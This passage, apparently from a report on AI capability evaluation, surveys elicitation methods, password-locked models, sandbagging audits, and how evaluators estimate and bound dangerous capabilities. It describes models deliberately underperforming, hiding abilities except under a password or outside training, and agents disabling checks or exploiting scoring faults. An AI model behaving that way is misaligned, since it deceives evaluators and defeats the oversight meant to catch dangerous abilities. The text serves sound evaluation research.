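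The other side asked for evidence that the extra work made much difference. One participant pointed out that Claude Opus 4 solved 67% of the problems in SWE-bench, a software repair test, with little more than a command line, and 74% with a fuller scaffold. They also said that METR had at one point outperformed many commercial scaffolds on its own tasks, but that all its scaffolding work had still gained less than waiting six months for better-trained models.

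They also disagreed about how much future scaffolds could get out of today's models. People in 2020 did not know most of what GPT-3 could do, and the first side expected that in three years the same would turn out to be true of today's models. The other side replied that models often fail at hard bugs because their reasoning is too shallow, and that a better scaffold can't do much about this. Experiments with present scaffolds can't settle the disagreement. One participant guessed that spending far more computation on each task might be equivalent to moving 6 to 12 months ahead, but would cost too much to be practical for most purposes.

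The disagreement was narrower for tasks other than coding. Several participants thought developers had done much less to elicit what models can do in simulated businesses or while browsing the web, where the only scaffold might come from a small research project. One believed that many of the errors in such tests came from poor elicitation, because models made fewer of them in Claude Code. Another replied that using a graphical interface is harder for current models than coding, so a higher error rate there is only weak evidence of poor elicitation.

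METR's results since then on software tasks support those who doubted that evaluators lag far behind. The ARC-AGI-3 results support the view that they do, for at least one kind of task that developers had not built their products around. A benchmark organisation with capable staff had been testing OpenAI's models under conditions that hid most of what they could do, and two existing settings fixed the problem.

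### When the gains shrink

A scaffold adds less once developers have trained its function into the model. Reasoning models, for example, no longer need the 2022 prompt to think step by step. Developers now also train models on long tool-use tasks that require them to plan, check their work and recover from errors. An advisor or planner in the scaffold then mostly suggests steps the model would have taken anyway. This may be why METR's simple loop did as well as commercial software.

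Gains also shrink when scores are already near the top of the scale. Astra gained almost nothing from extra reasoning with the Provider Adapter because it already scored close to the maximum without it. A harder test might well have shown a difference.

On ARC-AGI-3, the stronger model depended more on its scaffold. Similar changes to memory added 25 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score and at least 36 to the score of the stronger model, Astra, though the gains are only roughly comparable because Sol played the public games and Astra the official ones. A model that plans well loses more when the harness discards its plans. Training a model to reason at length in private can thus remove the need for one kind of scaffold while making it more harmful to omit another.

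This may also reconcile ARC Prize's results with METR's. METR compared working agents that all let the model see the results of its actions and differed in further refinements. ARC Prize compared a harness that preserved the model's reasoning with one that did not. Refining a scaffold that already works is very different from restoring something essential, even though both count as "improving the scaffold".

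The benefit of a tool can grow with ability, because a model has to be capable enough to use it. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to navigate, then added one for combat and one to predict the guards' patrols. It used another program to check its predictions against what happened. A weaker model with the same access would not have had these programs to run. ARC Prize attributes the PRO-LONG results to the model and its tools together, and notes that its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

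## Testing elicitation methods on models with planted abilities

Suppose a better prompt raises a model's score from 40% to 60%. The prompt closed almost the whole elicitation gap if the model could have reached 62%, but only a little more than a third of it if the model could have reached 95%. Evaluators cannot tell which is true of an ordinary model, because they can estimate its ceiling, $A^{*}$, only from the methods they have already tried.

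Planted abilities supply the missing answer. Researchers train a model to have an ability and to hide it, usually by making the model answer well only when the prompt includes a password. They then try to recover the ability without the password. The share they recover is

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{elicited}} - A_{\text{locked}}}{A_{\text{password}} - A_{\text{locked}}}$$

If a model scores 30% without its password, 70% with it and 60% after elicitation, then $R = 30/40$, or 75%.

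*Password-locked models*, a forum post from the research group Redwood Research, argues that studying such models shows how well evaluations work on a model that "isn't trying" and how well an organisation could hide what its model can do.

### Locking and unlocking a model

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) planted abilities in writing code, solving mathematics problems, criticising faulty programs and answering multiple-choice questions. They trained models to give good answers when a problem included a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. In the code task, for instance, a 7-billion-parameter model imitated one with 1 billion. A tester without the password therefore sees ordinary bad programs, with no refusals or obvious sabotage.

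The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models on correct solutions. For tasks with long answers, a single solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 solutions did little better than four. The multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. One likely reason is that a letter from A to D carries at most two bits of information, while a whole program contains much more information about how the model should answer.

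The quality of the solutions mattered more than their number. When the solutions came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below what they could do with the password, however many solutions they were given. This is a problem for evaluators who want to test a model on tasks it does better than anyone available to write the solutions.

Evaluators who can recognise good solutions but can't write them can use reinforcement learning (RL) instead. The model attempts many problems, a program marks the answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This recovered most of the ability in code and criticism. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated such a poor mathematician that it seldom produced a correct answer to learn from. RL failed on a model that output random text, because there were no successful attempts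 to reinforce.

In one check, fine-tuning the locked model on the weak model's answers slightly raised its score on two of the four tasks, even though those answers should have taught it nothing useful. So part of the gain from fine-tuning on good solutions may come from disturbing the lock.

### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared a wider range of methods. They gave the model worked examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting), wrote the first words of its answer (prefilling), changed its internal states while it ran (activation steering), or fine-tuned it. They tested both ordinary password-locked models and circuit-broken ones, which had extra training to divert their internal states whenever the password is missing.

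*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) summarizes tests of elicitation methods by Hofstätter and colleagues. Prompting and fine-tuning recovered hidden knowledge in multiple-choice tests, but steering did not. Only fine-tuning worked for writing code, so they recommended fine-tuning.

Le and colleagues dispute the result for steering. The usual method adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state, which pushes the state some way in a chosen direction. They instead set the state's position along that direction to a particular value. If $h$ is the state, $v$ is a direction of length one that separates good answers from deliberately bad ones, and $t^{*}$ is the position when the model answers well, the new state is

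$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v + t^{*}v$$

In one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the locked position was −28 and the unlocked position was +68. Accuracy stayed low as the researchers moved the state up from −28, then rose steeply around +31. Setting the position to zero recovered only 26% of the gap, because zero is well short of that threshold. A small shift in the right direction could fail for the same reason.

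On models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, setting the position recovered 99% and 94% of the gap for two versions of Mistral-7B and 44% for Gemma-2-9B. It failed on a circuit-broken model.

These results show that steering can open a password lock, but finding $v$ and $t^{*}$ required the password, which a real evaluator may not have. Le and colleagues found them by comparing the password-locked model's internal states with and without it. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, also needed examples of honest behaviour. They compared the model's attention heads, which combine information from different places in the text, under honest instructions and under instructions to underperform. Switching off the heads whose connections had weakened most recovered more of the ability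 than switching off random ones, and lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points. An evaluator who already knows how to make the model answer honestly has less need for either method.

### An audit without the password

In these experiments, the testers knew that the model had a hidden ability. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) removed that advantage in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, including two with a password lock, Cedar and Oak. A second team had to work out which models were underperforming and on which tests.

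At first the second team couldn't train the models, so it relied mostly on prompts, including worked examples and sixteen other sets of instructions, and looked for large improvements. It classified only one model correctly. Cedar gained less from the prompts than two harmless models did, and harmless models sometimes improved even when the added text had nothing to do with the task.

The team then fine-tuned each model on a single correct solution from a stronger model. This fully restored Cedar's hidden performance, and a check after the game found that it did the same for Oak. But the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. It hadn't had time to train Oak on the relevant task, and harmless models also improved, by 10 points in two cases.

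Those false alarms matter less to an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do, because the extra 10 points count whether or not anyone hid them.

Training on a solution to one kind of task did not always improve performance on another. Cedar underperformed on many tests, and training it on one science question also raised its score on hacking exercises by 17 points. Oak underperformed only on the hacking exercises, and training it on other tasks did not help it there. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that training on one locked subject could unlock others, even those with different passwords, but that training on a subject outside the lock did little. If evaluators can't write a correct solution to a task of the kind being tested, a lock limited to that kind of task may therefore remain in place.

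Oak also shows that the planted answer isn't always the true ceiling. Its password raised its score on the hacking exercises by 13 points, but training on one solution raised it by about 35, so $R$ is about 270%. Either the password never brought out everything Oak could do, or the training taught it something. (The team also kept whichever stage of training scored highest on the test, which favours lucky results.)

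### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Most models have no password that unlocks an ability for comparison, so an evaluator has to judge from the training whether the ability was already there. The usual argument is that if a handful of examples produces a skill, the model must already have had most of it, because so few examples can't contain it. Training may have taught the skill if it took thousands of examples.

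*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* turns this argument into a measurement. Before the model trains on each example, the researcher records how surprising the model finds the correct answer, in bits. An answer with probability $p$ has a surprise of $-\log_2 p$. If $\ell_i$ is the surprise at the $i$-th example and $L$ is the finished model's average surprise at new examples, then the excess description length is

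$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - L)$$

For example, two models might start by guessing on questions with four possible answers, at 2 bits per question, and both end training at 0.2 bits. The first gets there after one example, so its EDL is 1.8 bits. The second improves steadily over 1,000 examples, with an average excess of 0.9 bits, so its EDL is about 900 bits. Their scores before and after training are the same, but the second model absorbed 500 times as much information.

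One example can be enough when the model only needs to find out which of its skills to use. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" could reasonably answer "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and a single example shows which kind of answer the tester wants. *Bits That Count*, which applies the measure to real models, reports that bringing out an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to reach comparable performance.

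Researchers have also limited how many parameters training can change. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used RL to bring a version of Qwen2.5 to 91% on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K by training only 13 parameters (26 bytes). Instructions for doing school mathematics wouldn't fit in 26 bytes, so nearly everything the model needed must already have been in it.

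That argument is strong, but the size of the change still isn't a reliable measure of what was missing. Morris and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on solutions needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. The model and the skill were the same, so the difference came from the training method.

A small amount of training can also teach a model something it didn't know. In the audit, one demonstration of noughts and crosses brought most models close to a perfect score. The computer opponent always made the same moves, so a model could win every game by copying the demonstration. A single example could also teach a model the rule about JavaScript's months, as a content hint can.

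*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that most of the gain from a short period of RL came from learning the format. After 2,000 further steps, accuracy under lenient grading rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which looks more like a real improvement in reasoning. Scoring only the final answers, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* recommends, would keep much of the effect of format out of the measurement.

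Needing many examples is even weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability. Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models were able to answer the multiple-choice questions but needed a few hundred examples to show it. In a toy task, models locked from the start of training also had the ability, but they needed two to four times as much data to show it as models locked later.

Model size makes these results harder to interpret. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning on 29 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 brought out substantial reasoning ability in a model with 32 billion parameters, but versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse. The large model may already have had more of the ability, but it may also learn faster from the same solutions, and the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

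For a safety decision, the distinction sometimes matters less than how much effort it takes to bring out the skill. Someone who can bring out a dangerous skill with 29 examples has access to it either way, and it belongs in $A^{*}$ if those examples fit the budget.

### What base models can do in many attempts

RL raises the same question on a larger scale, since developers use it to turn a base model, which has only had its initial training on text, into a reasoning model. An obvious test is to give the base model many attempts at the problems the reasoning model solves.

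*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared base models with their RL-trained versions across several model families. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up when given enough attempts. The study concludes that all the trained models' lines of reasoning were already present in the base models. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examined 29 GSM8K problems that one model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved an average of 23.5% of them in a single attempt, 78% within eight attempts and all 29 within 64.

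The researchers had classed those problems as failures after one answer each, so the problems were never far beyond the model's ability. A model can also reach a correct final number through faulty reasoning, and 64 attempts give it many chances to get lucky. This weakens the claim that the base model could already reason its way to every answer. But the base model still got many of these problems right some of the time, and RL made its success more reliable.

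Further training may not be necessary to improve a base model's single-attempt results. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) reports that a better way of choosing among the model's possible outputs did about as well as reinforcement learning on single-attempt tests of mathematics, code and science.

The best evidence on the other side comes from a problem family called Manufactoria-HAS. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a small Qwen3 model fully solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each. After RL in several stages, it could solve them all. The 12,800 failed attempts put its original average success rate below about 0.02%, so RL did much more than make the model reliable at something it could already do occasionally. RL that rewarded only complete solutions would have had almost nothing to reinforce at first, so the staging was presumably essential.

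Even so, this may not be an entirely new skill. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that RL creates abilities by improving simpler skills until the model can combine them. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each right 60% of the time. It will get all 20 right about once in 27,000 attempts, so it will seem unable to solve the problem at all. If training raises the rate for each step to 95%, the model solves the whole problem 36% of the time. The steps were latent and became more reliable, but the ability to solve the whole problem is, in practice, new.

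This would explain why both sides have good evidence. A survey, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), found that about two thirds of the studies it covered mainly reported better results on a single attempt, while about a third reported that the model could solve more problems over many attempts. New abilities appeared most reliably when the base model was clearly better than guessing but not close to perfect. Another survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), similarly suggests that RL makes a model more reliable at what it can already do and may add new behaviour near the edge of its competence. The question is still debated (*What RL Brings to Reasoning*, 2026).

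If a base model sometimes succeeds at a task, further training will probably make it succeed often. Training could do the same even for a model that fails 128 times in a row.

### Abilities that nobody hid

An elicitation method that works on a planted ability may not work on an ordinary one. A password-locked model can already recall the right information and apply it to the task, and the lock only stops the result from appearing. Another model might know how JavaScript numbers the months but not use the rule on a faulty invoice program. It has no lock to remove, so training has to build a connection between the rule and the task that may never have existed.

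Greenblatt and colleagues point out that they had specially trained their models to do the hidden task well, which probably made the ability easier to recover than an ordinary latent one. Password locks can also be crude. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted internal states from a prompt with a password into a run without one. States from a prompt with the wrong password recovered the ability as fully as states from the right one, although a real password check would have rejected the wrong password.

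In other ways, planted abilities are harder to elicit, because researchers build some locks to withstand particular methods. Greenblatt and colleagues put a correct worked example in every multiple-choice prompt so that the model learned to underperform despite it, and Cedar's makers set out to defeat the auditors. Nothing in an ordinary model resists elicitation like this, which may be why the simple phrase "Let's think step by step" once added 61 points to a score.

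Abilities could be even harder to elicit from a model that underperforms to serve its own goals. Taylor and colleagues note that such a model might fail so consistently that RL has no successes to reinforce, or it might do well whenever it detects training and badly elsewhere. Password-locked models follow a fixed rule and don't adapt in this way.

Planted abilities are therefore more useful for identifying bad elicitation methods than for confirming good ones. When prompting fails to unlock Cedar, we learn that prompting can miss a large gap, but when fine-tuning succeeds, we learn only that it removes this kind of lock. Researchers could match ordinary failures more closely by teaching a model some invented facts and, separately, a task on which those facts would help, without showing it the two together. They would know that the model had learned both, and could see which methods got it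 to connect them.

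## From a measured gap to a claim about capability

An evaluator has to estimate an ordinary model's ceiling from the tasks it fails, because the model has no password that reveals it. The ceiling is probably well above the score if a small fix to the test would turn many of the failures into successes, and probably closer to the score if nobody can see how to fix them.

### Sorting the failures

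METR's March 2024 elicitation guidelines turn this idea into a procedure. The evaluator gives the model basic training in following instructions and using tools, runs it with the best available scaffold, and sorts the remaining failures into three kinds.

Spurious failures have little to do with the ability in question, and a simple fix works on nearly any task. For example, the scaffold may cut off the end of the instructions, or the model may submit an unchecked answer with most of its token budget unused. Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. Other failures involve tradeoffs, where a fix for one task could hurt performance on others. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but if the evaluator tells it to check less, it may make more mistakes on other tasks.

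The evaluator first fixes the main causes of failure on a set of practice tasks, then moves to separate test tasks. METR lets the evaluator correct spurious failures on the test tasks too, by repairing the fault and rerunning the task, patching the run and letting it continue, or counting it as a success, but real failures still count as failures. Tradeoffs can be treated as either spurious or real, but the evaluator has to decide which while still working on the practice tasks.

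METR suggests signs that a model's failure is spurious: an attentive person with no special knowledge of the task could spot and correct it, and it keeps happening in the same direction. The line between spurious failures and tradeoffs is still blurred. METR lists giving up with plenty of budget left as spurious, but abandoning an approach too easily as a tradeoff, and one transcript could fit both descriptions.

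METR calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". When it published them, it had not run a full evaluation this way or confirmed that the three kinds of failure behave differently. It hoped that a small, experienced team could finish the work within a month, even though someone has to read every test run that falls short of the best score.

AISI's protocol mostly covers the experiments that produce the scores. Its researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot study, and keep tuning data out of the final test. They also record the techniques that failed so that colleagues don't repeat them. AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft. It says that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks, so an evaluator can't assume that last year's best prompt still works well.

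### An invented example

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 tasks under four conditions, which the evaluator chose beforehand using other tasks. The numbers are invented.

| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 30 |
| Bare prompt with a neutral filler | 33 |
| Bare prompt with a relevance hint | 42 |
| Scaffold, without the hint | 55 |

The hint seems to add 12 solved tasks, but an uninformative sentence of similar length adds three. The hint's content therefore accounts for nine of the 12.

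The model solves 30 tasks with the bare prompt and 55 with the scaffold. The evaluator can't add the 9 tasks gained from the hint to get 64, because the scaffold may already solve most of them. Only a run with both would show how many tasks the model solves with the two combined. Even then, the combined result might not count towards the model's score, since METR treats the need for a task-specific hint as a real failure.

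The evaluator reads the transcripts of the 45 tasks that the model failed with the scaffold. Twelve failures look spurious, nine look like tradeoffs and 24 look real. After the evaluator fixes the causes of the spurious failures and reruns those 12 tasks, the model solves eight.

| Group of tasks | Number | Counted in the low estimate | Counted in the high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved with the scaffold | 55 | 55 | 55 |
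| Spurious failures | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| Tradeoffs | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Real failures | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 63 | 76 |

The low estimate counts only tasks that the model has solved. The high estimate also counts every spurious failure and every tradeoff as a success, as METR's most generous rules allow. By these estimates, modest fixes could add 8 to 21 tasks.

The model may have solved some of the eight recovered tasks only because it got a second attempt. The evaluator could check this by also rerunning the 12 tasks without the repair. If the model solved two of them that way, the repair would account for only about six of the eight. All eight still count for a safety case if a user could also try twice.

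The range depends heavily on how the reader sorts the failures. If a second reader thought that five of the 24 real failures were fixable, the high estimate would rise to 81. Under METR's guidelines, a third party checks the sorting from the transcripts. It would also be sensible to have two people sort the failures separately and report how often they disagree.

Neither end of the range accounts for chance in which 100 tasks the evaluator used. A score of 63 out of 100 has a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 72%, and a score of 76 has one of about 67% to 83%. With this uncertainty included, the range for similar tasks is about 53% to 83%.

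### Comparing conditions on the same tasks

The evaluator used the same 100 tasks in every condition, which makes differences between conditions easier to measure. If the set happens to contain many hard tasks, every score is lower, but much of that effect cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from another.

To use this, the evaluator has to look at the results task by task. Let $b$ be the number of tasks that the model solved with the hint but not with the filler, $c$ the number it solved with the filler but not with the hint, and $n$ the total number of tasks. The difference between the two success rates is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

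$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

Suppose $b = 12$ and $c = 3$. The difference is 9 points, with a standard error of 3.8 points and a 95% interval from about 2 to 16 points. An evaluator who treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of tasks would get an interval from −4 to 22 points and conclude that the hint might have had no effect.

The same totals can hide a much less certain result. If 25 tasks went one way and 16 the other, the difference would still be 9 points, but the interval would run from −3 to 21. Reporting 33 and 42 is therefore not enough for a reader to judge the hint. (With several runs per task, the evaluator would average them first and then work with one difference per task.)

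Another method is to draw many random samples of tasks from the original set, with repeats allowed, and see how much the result varies. METR did this in its 2024 study, where GPT-4 agents scored 30% with a simple scaffold and 38% with METR's most elaborate one, each give or take 6 points. If the two errors were independent, the interval for the 8-point gain would be roughly −0.5 to 16.5 points, which includes zero. Since both agents attempted the same tasks, drawing each task's two results together might have narrowed that interval.

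However, METR's 195 tasks came from only 12 families of similar tasks. If tasks within a family tend to succeed or fail together, they provide less information than 195 independent tasks would, and resampling them one at a time makes the interval too narrow.

NIST, the US standards agency, recommends a more elaborate approach that uses generalised linear mixed models, which can separate differences between questions from differences between AI systems. Based on data from 22 AI models on three benchmarks, NIST reports that this method often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

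### Re-scoring the best prompt

An evaluator who tries many prompts and reports the best score will usually report a score that is too high. Suppose 20 versions of the hint are equally good, and each gives the model a 42% chance on every task. Over 100 tasks, the scores will have a standard deviation of about 5 points from luck alone, and the best of the 20 will average about 51. Compared with the filler's 33, the hint would appear to add 18 solved tasks when it really adds 9.

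In practice, luck usually produces smaller differences, because a model solves some tasks every time and never solves others. But a prompt can also raise a score by fitting the particular tasks tested, for instance by warning against a mistake that is rare on other tasks. Running the winning prompt once on new tasks removes both errors, whereas rerunning it on the same tasks would remove only the error due to luck.

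The most recent official guidance makes this a central rule. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) comes from a group of ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, and describes tuning on the tasks used for the final result as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests dividing the tasks into three separate sets:

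- two to five tasks for trying things out by hand,
- 70 to 80% of the tasks for choosing prompts and settings,
- 20 to 30% for a single final test.

These shares are a rule of thumb, and they work badly for small benchmarks. With 100 tasks, the final test might contain only 25. If the model solved 14 of them (56%), the 95% confidence interval would run from about 37% to 73%. According to the guidance, the number of tuning tasks usually matters more than their share of the benchmark, so an evaluator with thousands of tasks can tune on a small fraction and keep the rest for the final test.

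A much lower score on the final test than on the tuning tasks suggests that the prompt or scaffold is overfitted to the tuning tasks. In that case, METR recommends also testing a less closely fitted agent, because the tuning may have lowered the test score. An evaluator trying to measure maximum performance could otherwise report a score below what a simpler prompt would achieve.

### Adding a margin

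So far the estimate covers faults that people already know how to fix. It leaves out techniques that nobody has thought of yet, which may matter more for a model that people will use for years. METR's example protocol therefore adds a safety margin to the score.

In its GPT-4 study, METR tried to estimate how large the margin should be. The 8 points came from its work on tools, prompts and a system for choosing among possible actions. If 8 points is a fair guide, the invented model's range of 63 to 76 becomes 71 to 84.

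Suppose the developer has promised extra precautions for any model that can solve 85% of these tasks. With the bare prompt, the model seems to miss that threshold by 55 points. The high estimate with the margin misses it by only one point, and chance in which tasks were chosen could easily account for more than that. The evaluator can't honestly say that the model is below the threshold, even though it never solved more than 63 tasks.

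The 8-point gain is weak support for any particular margin. METR chose moderately easy tasks on which it expected agents to differ, which may have exaggerated the gain. But it could not fully retrain the model, it left out several obvious techniques, and most of its tasks had nothing to do with dangerous abilities, so the gain available to an attacker could be larger. Eli and Joel, in *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, set out to forecast such gains as multiples of training computation, but warned that their write-up contained a lot of guesswork.

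An evaluator can improve on a borrowed margin by checking old predictions. METR suggests having another team try to beat the reported score, and later comparing the projected score with the score people achieved. If models tested a year ago have since gained 15 points on average, a margin of 8 is too small.

### Which score answers which question

A single number can't serve every purpose, because comparing two prompts requires fixed settings, while testing what a model can do requires settings that suit that model. The International Network advises evaluators to score all answers by the same rules, but to decide based on the evaluation's purpose whether to give every model the same prompt.

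| Question | Suitable condition | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| What does the model do unaided? | Bare prompt | 30% |
| Did it fail to apply something it already had? | Relevance hint compared with filler | 9 points |
| What will an ordinary user get? | The product as sold, with typical requests and its usual safeguards | About 30%, or 55% if the product includes the scaffold |
| What could a well-resourced user get? | The best scaffold, with fixable faults repaired | 63–76% |
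| What might people get from it later? | The same, with a margin | 71–84% |

The estimate for a well-resourced user is probably still too low, because the hypothetical evaluator never fine-tuned the model. Experiments with planted abilities have shown that fine-tuning can recover abilities that prompting does not.

"Well-resourced" also covers very different people. AISI distinguishes malicious users by their skill in elicitation, their knowledge of the subject, and the computation they can afford. A chemist with little interest in software may write excellent prompts but never build an agent, while a criminal group may build agents but not write excellent prompts. Each would have a different set of conditions and a different budget, and so a different $A^{*}$.

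*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that developers should publish results both with and without safeguards. The results without safeguards estimate the harm someone could do with unrestricted access, and comparing the two sets helps show how well the safeguards work. If a model scores low mostly because it refuses, the score is evidence about its safeguards rather than its capability, and it applies only while those safeguards keep working.

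### From failed elicitation to bounded risk

Developers often want to argue that they tried hard to get a dangerous result, failed, and can therefore treat the risk as small. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examines the assumptions behind this argument. It needs at least four premises:

1. The test tasks are no harder than the steps needed to cause the real harm.
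2. The testers are at least as good at getting results from the model as the people who might misuse it.
3. The model did not underperform in some way that the testers' methods left in place.
4. The model, its tools and its users stay much as they were in the test, or the developer tests again when they change.

Evaluators have a fair amount of control over task difficulty. They can't test a real attack, so they use substitutes, and a model's failure is reassuring only if the substitute is easier than the attack. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) asks for easier substitutes in tests of safeguards. But an attacker may have several routes to the same harm. A model that can't write a new exploit may still be able to find a company that never installed last year's update, and a test of exploit-writing would miss that.

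Whether the testers are good enough depends on how their labour and skill compare with the attackers'. Redwood Research imagines a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The team probably outnumbers all the likely attackers of that kind combined, and its members are probably more skilled. It also reads the same published research, so it should keep up as methods improve. The team would be a poor substitute for a state's intelligence service, or for everyone who might experiment with a model whose weights are public.

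Real testing often falls well short of 100 people. METR had about ten days to work on OpenAI's o1 in 2024, too little time to resolve the spurious failures. Small changes to the scaffold were still producing substantial gains, and METR said it couldn't confidently place an upper bound on what the model could do. Testers who stop while elicitation is still working have not shown that it fails.

The premise that the model did not underperform is the hardest to check. The model might hold back on purpose, be averse to dangerous tasks, or imitate how people work when another method would give better results. Developers can remove many such habits by training a version of the model to comply with every request. Redwood Research expects this to work on any habit that also appears during the training, such as a general reluctance to cause harm.

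A model that holds back on only one task could go undetected. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five, and the model fails a test of whether it can collude with copies of itself. If the model underperforms only on collusion, training on the first five tasks did nothing to correct that. Oak, the planted model that underperformed only on hacking exercises, behaved much like this.

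Training on the right task can also fail. People can't reward good work they don't recognise, or demonstrate methods they would never use. On RE-Bench, a set of research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants, so an agent that learned to work like a person might do worse. Reinforcement learning lets the model find its own methods, but it may not find good ones when there are very many to search through.

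Developers could argue instead that the model is unlikely to be sandbagging. A score below the trend of earlier models would suggest sandbagging, as would solving hard problems while failing easier ones of the same kind. Redwood Research also thought that the models of its time were barely capable of the reasoning that deliberate underperformance requires. That evidence weakens as models improve. The other two signs help only where evaluators know roughly what score to expect, and nobody has a good idea of how well a model should do at some tasks, such as evading a probe that reads its internal states.

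The premise that conditions stay stable is false for nearly every model over a long enough period, because scaffolds and training methods improve. Redwood Research proposes repeating the tests at intervals and responding if a new method makes the model more dangerous. This works while the developer controls the model. If the weights have been published or stolen, a later test can show that the model has become dangerous, but nobody can withdraw it, so the first estimate needs a margin for all later improvements.

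The argument can therefore support a limited claim, for example that people with up to a certain level of skill and budget are unlikely to get a dangerous result from the model before the next test. METR asks evaluators to make a similarly limited declaration, that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. Evaluators don't have to rule out that another team could try 100 strategies and find one that works within a week.

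### What ordinary users get

The opposite complaint is that heavy elicitation makes models look better than they are. Few people spend weeks on a scaffold or read failed runs to repair them. A company deciding whether to buy the invented model would learn little from the high estimate of 76, which includes 13 tasks the model never solved.

The complaint is correct about such uses. Someone who wants to know whether a model will do a job needs to test the ordinary product with typical prompts and measure its consistency. A business can plan much more easily around a model that always solves the same half of its tasks than around one that solves each task half the time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that its researchers' work on agent reliability is relevant to the US government's draft guidance on benchmarks.

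Elicitation still matters when measuring typical performance. The International Network notes that elicitation doesn't always aim for an upper bound, and that evaluators who want a realistic score must test the model as people would actually use it. A format error that no real user would encounter makes a score unrealistic, as does a hint that no real user would give.

Heavy elicitation can also produce successes that aren't real. A model may find the answer online, disable a failing check, or exploit a fault in the scoring, and more attempts give it more chances to do so. METR lets evaluators correct such cases too, but with stricter conditions, because a developer who wanted a low score could dismiss genuine successes as flukes. An evaluator may change and re-run a task only if its code clearly differs from its specification, or if people now find it significantly easier than they did originally.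 (METR handles memorised answers separately, and asks for specific evidence before an evaluator drops the task.)

A developer that overestimates a dangerous ability may delay a useful product or pay for safeguards it didn't need, but if it underestimates one, it may release a model that it can't take back. This is a good reason to base precautions on the high estimate, though it doesn't justify advertising that estimate as the performance customers will get. Even in a safety case, passing every test doesn't show that a model would enable someone to cause harm, because the remaining steps may need equipment or experience. Studies that compare people working with and without the model measure its effect more directly than any score for the model alone.

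### What officials ask for and what developers disclose

European rules on elicitation are the most demanding. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI applies only to providers of models that pose what EU law calls systemic risk. It commits them to methods that are often at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

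The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises what an appendix to the chapter requires of elicitation. Providers must minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during tests. Their effort must match the capabilities of people who might misuse the model and the setting where they expect the model to be used. The methods it lists include more computation, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and better prompts.

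The standard of matching potential misusers' capabilities is close to Google DeepMind's own, which is to match the effort a motivated bad actor would make. Both leave the developer to judge who that actor is, so a developer that worries only about amateurs can meet either standard with much less work than one that worries about states.

American guidance is voluntary, and the versions discussed here are still drafts. NIST's January 2025 draft on misuse recommends that developers maximise a model's performance through prompts, scaffolds, fine-tuning or other means. If an attacker could put in more effort than the evaluators did, developers should allow for the difference when interpreting the results, but the draft gives no method for deciding how much to allow. Developers should also record their prompts and settings in enough detail for someone to reproduce the test.

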